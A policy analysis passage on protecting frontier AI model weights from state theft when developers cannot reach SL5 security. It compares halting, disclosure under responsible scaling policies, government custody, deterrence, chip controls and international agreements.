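Besides reducing sales, classification would stop independent researchers from testing the most dangerous models, and the public would have to trust the government's judgment of both the danger and the safeguards. The public is already starting to have to do this with commercial models. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the White House has kept the review framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such reviews as reasonable but proposes publishing the thresholds while keeping the test methods classified. The government has long done this with encryption, publishing the key lengths that triggered export controls.

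Most allies would lose access as well, because the government can share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement. Britain has had one for nuclear weapons since 1958, so its AI Security Institute might still be able to test a classified model. Outsiders don't know whether the current review system already prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

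Classification's effect on talent could last longest. A developer that expects its best model to be classified has a reason to hire only citizens, and foreign researchers have a reason to work elsewhere, possibly for a competitor abroad. If this slowed American developers, it would shorten the lead that classification was meant to protect.

These burdens are smallest for a company that uses its best model only for internal research and already restricts access to it, and largest for one that depends on customers and an international staff. For the second kind of company, it makes more sense to classify the test questions and any dangerous answers, and to classify the weights only if testing shows that they contain a weapon design and no filtered version would be safe if stolen. The government could also protect the weights without classifying them.

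## What should happen if no developer can meet the requirement?

No developer is known to meet SL5 today, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If a model crosses a state-level uplift threshold before then, filtering its training data probably won't make it useless to a state, and classifying the model could still leave its weights less protected than SL5 requires. Developers and governments would have to choose among halting, carrying on openly, relying on government protection, deterring theft and seeking agreement with rivals.

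### Halting development

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a detailed plan for a halt, but only for models that needed ASL-3. If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard at once, it would first look for a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose isolated network. If no such measure worked, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any new model that became as capable as the one it could not protect, and resume only when it had adequate security. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go that far. It never wrote an equivalent plan for ASL-4.

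OpenAI's plan covers more dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Read literally, that commitment would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standard, before it had built anything. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release. Together, the two rules seem to allow further work only with working safeguards in place. An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigations. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, and its treatment of Astra that summer amounted to a partial halt.

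A halt protects the weights no matter how capable the attackers are, and a developer can carry it out alone. If the developer deletes every copy, a thief has nothing to take. The developer could instead keep one encrypted copy offline, divide the key among several people, and restore the model when better security is ready. That copy would still need guards, but it is much easier to protect than a running model.

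If one developer halts, its competitors carry on and can catch up. Suppose a developer with a four-month lead halts for the 24 months it needs to reach SL5. For the last 20 of those months, at least one rival has an equally capable model, possibly with weaker security. The halted developer also loses income and some of its influence over how others behave.

A halt might not persuade anyone else to stop, either. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a large grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic was still in this zone for biological weapons more than nine months after it activated ASL-3, despite helping to fund a large laboratory trial. Karnofsky argues that a company that halted in this zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, though he still thinks a unilateral pause could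 someday be the best way to warn others. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and led the development of its third policy, but the views are his own.

A halt by one developer can still reduce the risk of theft when rivals have equally capable models. Suppose three developers have such models, and a state has an independent 30 percent chance of stealing from each. The chance that it steals at least one model is 66 percent. If one developer halts and deletes its model, the chance falls to 51 percent. The benefit is smaller if the state redirects its spies to the other two developers, and it disappears once an open-weight model offers the same help with weapons.

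### Proceeding and disclosing the risk

Anthropic chose not to promise a halt. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
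- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, government action moved slowly, and policymakers gave priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Requirements beyond one company.** Anthropic's example was SL5, and it cited RAND's judgment that this was not yet possible.

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

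According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the old thresholds for state programs and dramatic AI acceleration within about two years. He saw no plausible way to build state-proof security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

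The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered a very costly halt. GovAI lists this incentive among the justifications for the change. A company that can continue after an unwelcome finding has less reason to suppress it. The incentive matters a great deal for weapons uplift because evaluators have so much room for judgment about what a model would add to a state program.

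Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, it must also publish how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected the decision, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

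Under this policy, a developer that can't reach SL5 would state publicly that its weights are not safe from the strongest states, then continue development. The statement could help lawmakers and customers. Foreign governments would also learn from it which developer has a valuable model and weak defenses, although they may know this already and Anthropic can redact sensitive details.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's new policy has almost no binding commitments. The policy asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough, and there is no fixed test a model must pass before release. Anthropic also dropped the requirement to prepare for a pause and hold exercises. Mowshowitz worries that a company that doesn't maintain the ability to pause won't seriously consider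 pausing.

He also pointed out that neither of Anthropic's two commitments to delay covers the case he thinks most likely, in which a strong rival has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. That is probably also the case in which a developer would most want to release a model it can't protect from states.

Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected to the change itself. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Some also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders have a financial interest in continuing. In a companion post, Zvi notes that the company abandoned an earlier commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous.

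Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had always relied on regulation and had included escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of people who relied on a promise. He also argued that the new reports would help outside auditors and lawmakers. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early post on these policies, supports part of his account. It argued that voluntary action would not be enough and that regulation and eventually international coordination were needed. But the post doesn't show what Anthropic's own staff told people. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in cases its commitments don't cover, which answers Zvi's objection only for readers who trust the company to use that discretion.

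Disclosure is worth having even if the critics are right about the broken promise. But it reduces the chance of theft only if someone outside the company can act on the report, such as a regulator with the power to require better security or a government able to provide it.

### Relaxing safeguards because a competitor has none

Escape clauses existed long before version 3.0. METR suggested in its introductory post on responsible scaling policies that a developer might continue past its own limits if competitors' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, now thinks this language was written with too much confidence that tests would clearly reveal danger.

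The two leading companies' 2025 clauses differ in how much they ask of a developer that lowers its safeguards.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it |
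| Reason or limit | Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
| What the company must disclose | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own models | That it is making the adjustment |
| Further duty | Invest significantly in making the case for US regulation | Stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim |

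OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both had OpenAI's clause, the one with weaker safeguards couldn't use it to weaken them further. Anthropic set no such limit. Even under OpenAI's clause, though, a company could drop from SL4 to slightly better than SL2 because one careless competitor was at SL2.

The reasoning behind both clauses applies to theft only if a spy could get the same help from the other company. That company may have crossed the same threshold with a model that is less useful to a particular weapons program, or it may serve a dangerous model with weak filters but guard its weights well. In the earlier example with three developers, each model still added about 15 percentage points to the state's chance of success. A developer that relaxes its security should therefore compare how easy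 the two models are to steal and what each would give a thief, not just check whether both have crossed a threshold.

### Government help and government custody

A government could help the developer meet the requirement. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes a national program for this. It argues that companies will underinvest in security because they suffer only part of the damage from a theft or a hidden backdoor. For instance, a foreign state could plant a backdoor for use in wartime without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. A company also falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for much stronger security.

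Nevo wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and intelligence support. Under his plan:

- The government would share some of its anti-tampering technology with chip makers and fund research on more secure AI hardware.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that programs behave as intended.
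- Civilian and defense agencies would develop staff screening, possibly with exceptions to employment law like those for nuclear plants.
- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using spies' methods that private testers can't reproduce.

He wants to make SL5 available without yet requiring anyone to use it. This avoids slowing companies down before a model is dangerous enough to justify doing so, but the government has to pay for tools that developers may decline to use.

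The buildings would come in stages. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would set up small pilot sites that could run models but not train large new ones. In an emergency, these sites could house a model that turned out to be critical after training. They would be the most immediately useful part of the plan for a developer stuck below SL5. The developer could move its weapons-capable model to a pilot site, delete its other copies and sell weaker models in the meantime. It would then not have to halt completely, though it couldn't train a successor at the site.

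Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. If $30 billion bought ten years of protection, the sites would have to prevent $250 million of expected harm a month to cover their cost. That is two and a half times the invented figure used earlier for stronger security. The comparison leaves out the protection the sites would provide against sabotage and ordinary commercial theft.

The US government has taken smaller steps. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys. Both concern AI that the government uses, so they might not apply to a company that offers its most dangerous model only to private customers.

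Government protection would also give one state more control over the technology. In Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale sites and contractors would help run them, much as they run the Energy Department's laboratories. Officials who control the sites could decide who uses the model, and might delay a company's work to win unrelated concessions. Zvi similarly worries that if a government decides whether a developer's safety argument is strong enough, officials could use their veto over releases as leverage.

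The state that protects a model may also use it to develop weapons. The Energy Department, one of the two agencies that Nevo suggests for building the sites, maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The United States has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, but it has no such obligation to give up its nuclear weapons. Moving a model into government custody could keep it from foreign weapons programs while giving the American program easier access. Whether that is a harm depends on one's view of the arsenal, but the original argument is about states in general and includes no reason to exclude the United States.

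Congress could reduce the problem by separating the right to guard a model from the right to use it. The developer might keep one part of the decryption key and an independent body might hold another, so the agency running the site could not start the model alone. A law could also forbid weapons work and require logs that outside inspectors review. These controls would be weakest in an emergency, when a government would have the strongest reason to override them and the power to do so.

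### Deterring theft and limiting what a thief can do

Governments can also try to deter theft by threatening retaliation. In the earlier example, a 50 percent chance of losing $4 billion to retaliation would not deter State A or State B from a top-priority theft. The table shows how large that loss would have to be to deter each state, if the other figures stay the same.

| Chance that the victim identifies the thief | State A | State B |
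|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than $6.8 billion | More than $5.2 billion |
| 20 percent | More than $17 billion | More than $13 billion |

Deterrence depends on detecting the theft, and the weak monitoring that lets a thief in may also hide who it was. The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. The governments that benefited from Fuchs and Khan suffered little lasting punishment, and a state might doubt that a rival would risk a serious conflict over a copied file.

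*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes the best-known deterrence scheme for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It uses threats of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance rather than theft. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on a rival's training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would notice, but a saboteur has to act before a rival's project succeeds, based on intelligence that may be wrong. Supporters can reply that states already have reasons to sabotage each other's projects, so it would be safer for them to agree on clear warnings and limits than to improvise.

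The scheme would do little about a weapons laboratory with a stolen model. A state can sabotage a huge data centre, but the laboratory might need only about 20 chips, which are easy to hide. Security strong enough to keep out states would also weaken the scheme, because the isolation that protects the weights from spies makes a project harder for rivals to watch or disrupt. If every leading state reached SL5, each would have less reason to fear theft, but it would also be harder for them to carry out the sabotage that this form of deterrence threatens.

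Chip controls could limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that report their location, as well as groups of 128 chips with very slow connections to the outside. Such a group could run a text-generating model, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. A thief with only these chips could use a stolen model but would struggle to train its successor.

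Chip controls could be enough to deter a theft. In the earlier example, a theft was worthwhile only if the model was worth more than $15 billion to the state. If chip controls halved the model's general value, its total value would fall from $22 billion to $12 billion for State A and from $18 billion to $13 billion for State B, and neither would attempt a top-priority theft. But the controls would barely reduce its value for weapons work, because a scientist can question a model on a small group of chips. They would not deter a state that valued the weapons help alone at more than $15 billion. They also don't restrict a state that makes its own chips.

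### Agreement among developers and states

An agreement could shorten the list of attackers a developer has to stop, which is the idea behind the clause in Anthropic's policy about participants in a credible safety regime. Anthropic thinks the best version would have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Countries would align their rules so that developers couldn't gain by moving to the country with the weakest rules. Until then, independent auditors could do some of the third parties' work under voluntary arrangements.

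Developers could begin by agreeing to adopt the same security at the same time. This would remove the competitive disadvantage that Nevo describes, but it wouldn't restrain a foreign intelligence service. Karnofsky is doubtful even about this first step, since he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and thinks it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down with Anthropic.

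States could promise not to steal weights, but the promise would be hard to check because a successful theft leaves the original in place. It would also have to cover every state capable of a top-tier operation. If there were five such states, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five would do so is about 59 percent. A developer relying on that promise would still want strong security.

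Limits on development are easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Technical tools, such as a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip that records what the chip does, could then help to show that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden training run. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Most of their proposals still needed years of research, but they argued that physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology if governments allowed them.

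Limits on how states use a finished model would depend on secure weights. Scher and Thiergart say that one promising way to monitor a model is to keep its weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely. If someone smuggled out a copy, a weapons laboratory could run the model elsewhere while inspectors saw full compliance at the declared site. They therefore list weight protection among the measures that need to start early. They also suggest that very strong weight security and export controls on chips could make an international agreement unnecessary for a time, since the United States could then regulate the leading models by itself.

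This creates a circular problem for developers that turn to an agreement because they can't secure their weights. A limit on training avoids part of it. If states agree not to build a weapons-capable model until SL5 is available, inspectors can focus on chips and training runs, and there is no finished model to steal. If such a model already exists, the agreement has to cover its copies too, which again requires security.

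Inspections also conflict with SL5, because they would bring foreign officials, some of them possibly spies, into buildings that should admit almost nobody. Inspectors could count chips without seeing the weights, but they would need much closer access to test a rival's model. Confidential computing might provide that access, though Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

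The United States and China have moved towards an incident hotline but have not accepted a verified limit on training. Amodei's proposals to pace development are more relevant because they would give security time to catch up. If every leading developer delayed a weapons-capable model from January 2027 to January 2029, the SL5 Task Force's target might be early enough. A delay in only one country would give less time if foreign developers could build such a model first.

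### How each response changes the original argument

The six premises were that (1) the model would materially help some state weapons programs, (2) some of those states want the help, (3) they have no easier way to get it, (4) some states can carry out the most sophisticated thefts, (5) weaker security would probably fail to stop them, and (6) the harm is unacceptable.

| Response | Premises it accepts | What it denies or works around | What it depends on |
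|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All six | Works around the assumption that the developer keeps a usable model | Rivals not reaching the same ability soon with weaker security |
| Proceed and disclose | 4 and 5, and possibly 1 and 2 | Denies 6 for the harm that one more developer adds; may also deny 3 if a rival's model is easier to steal | Honest reports and someone outside with the power to act on them |
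| Government help or custody | All six | Denies none and tries to provide the security that the argument requires | Time, money and limits on the government's own use of the model |
| Threats of retaliation | All six | Works around 4 by persuading capable states not to try | Detecting the theft, identifying the thief and making a believable threat |
| Chip controls | 4, 5 and 6, and mostly 1 to 3 | Work around the state's wider motive for theft but barely reduce the weapons help | The thief being unable to get enough unrestricted chips |
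| Agreement not to steal | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Works around 4 by removing participants from the likely attackers | Every state with top-tier hackers joining and complying |
| Agreement to pace development | 2 to 6 | Delays the point at which 1 becomes true | Verified limits on training, and SL5 being ready before they end |
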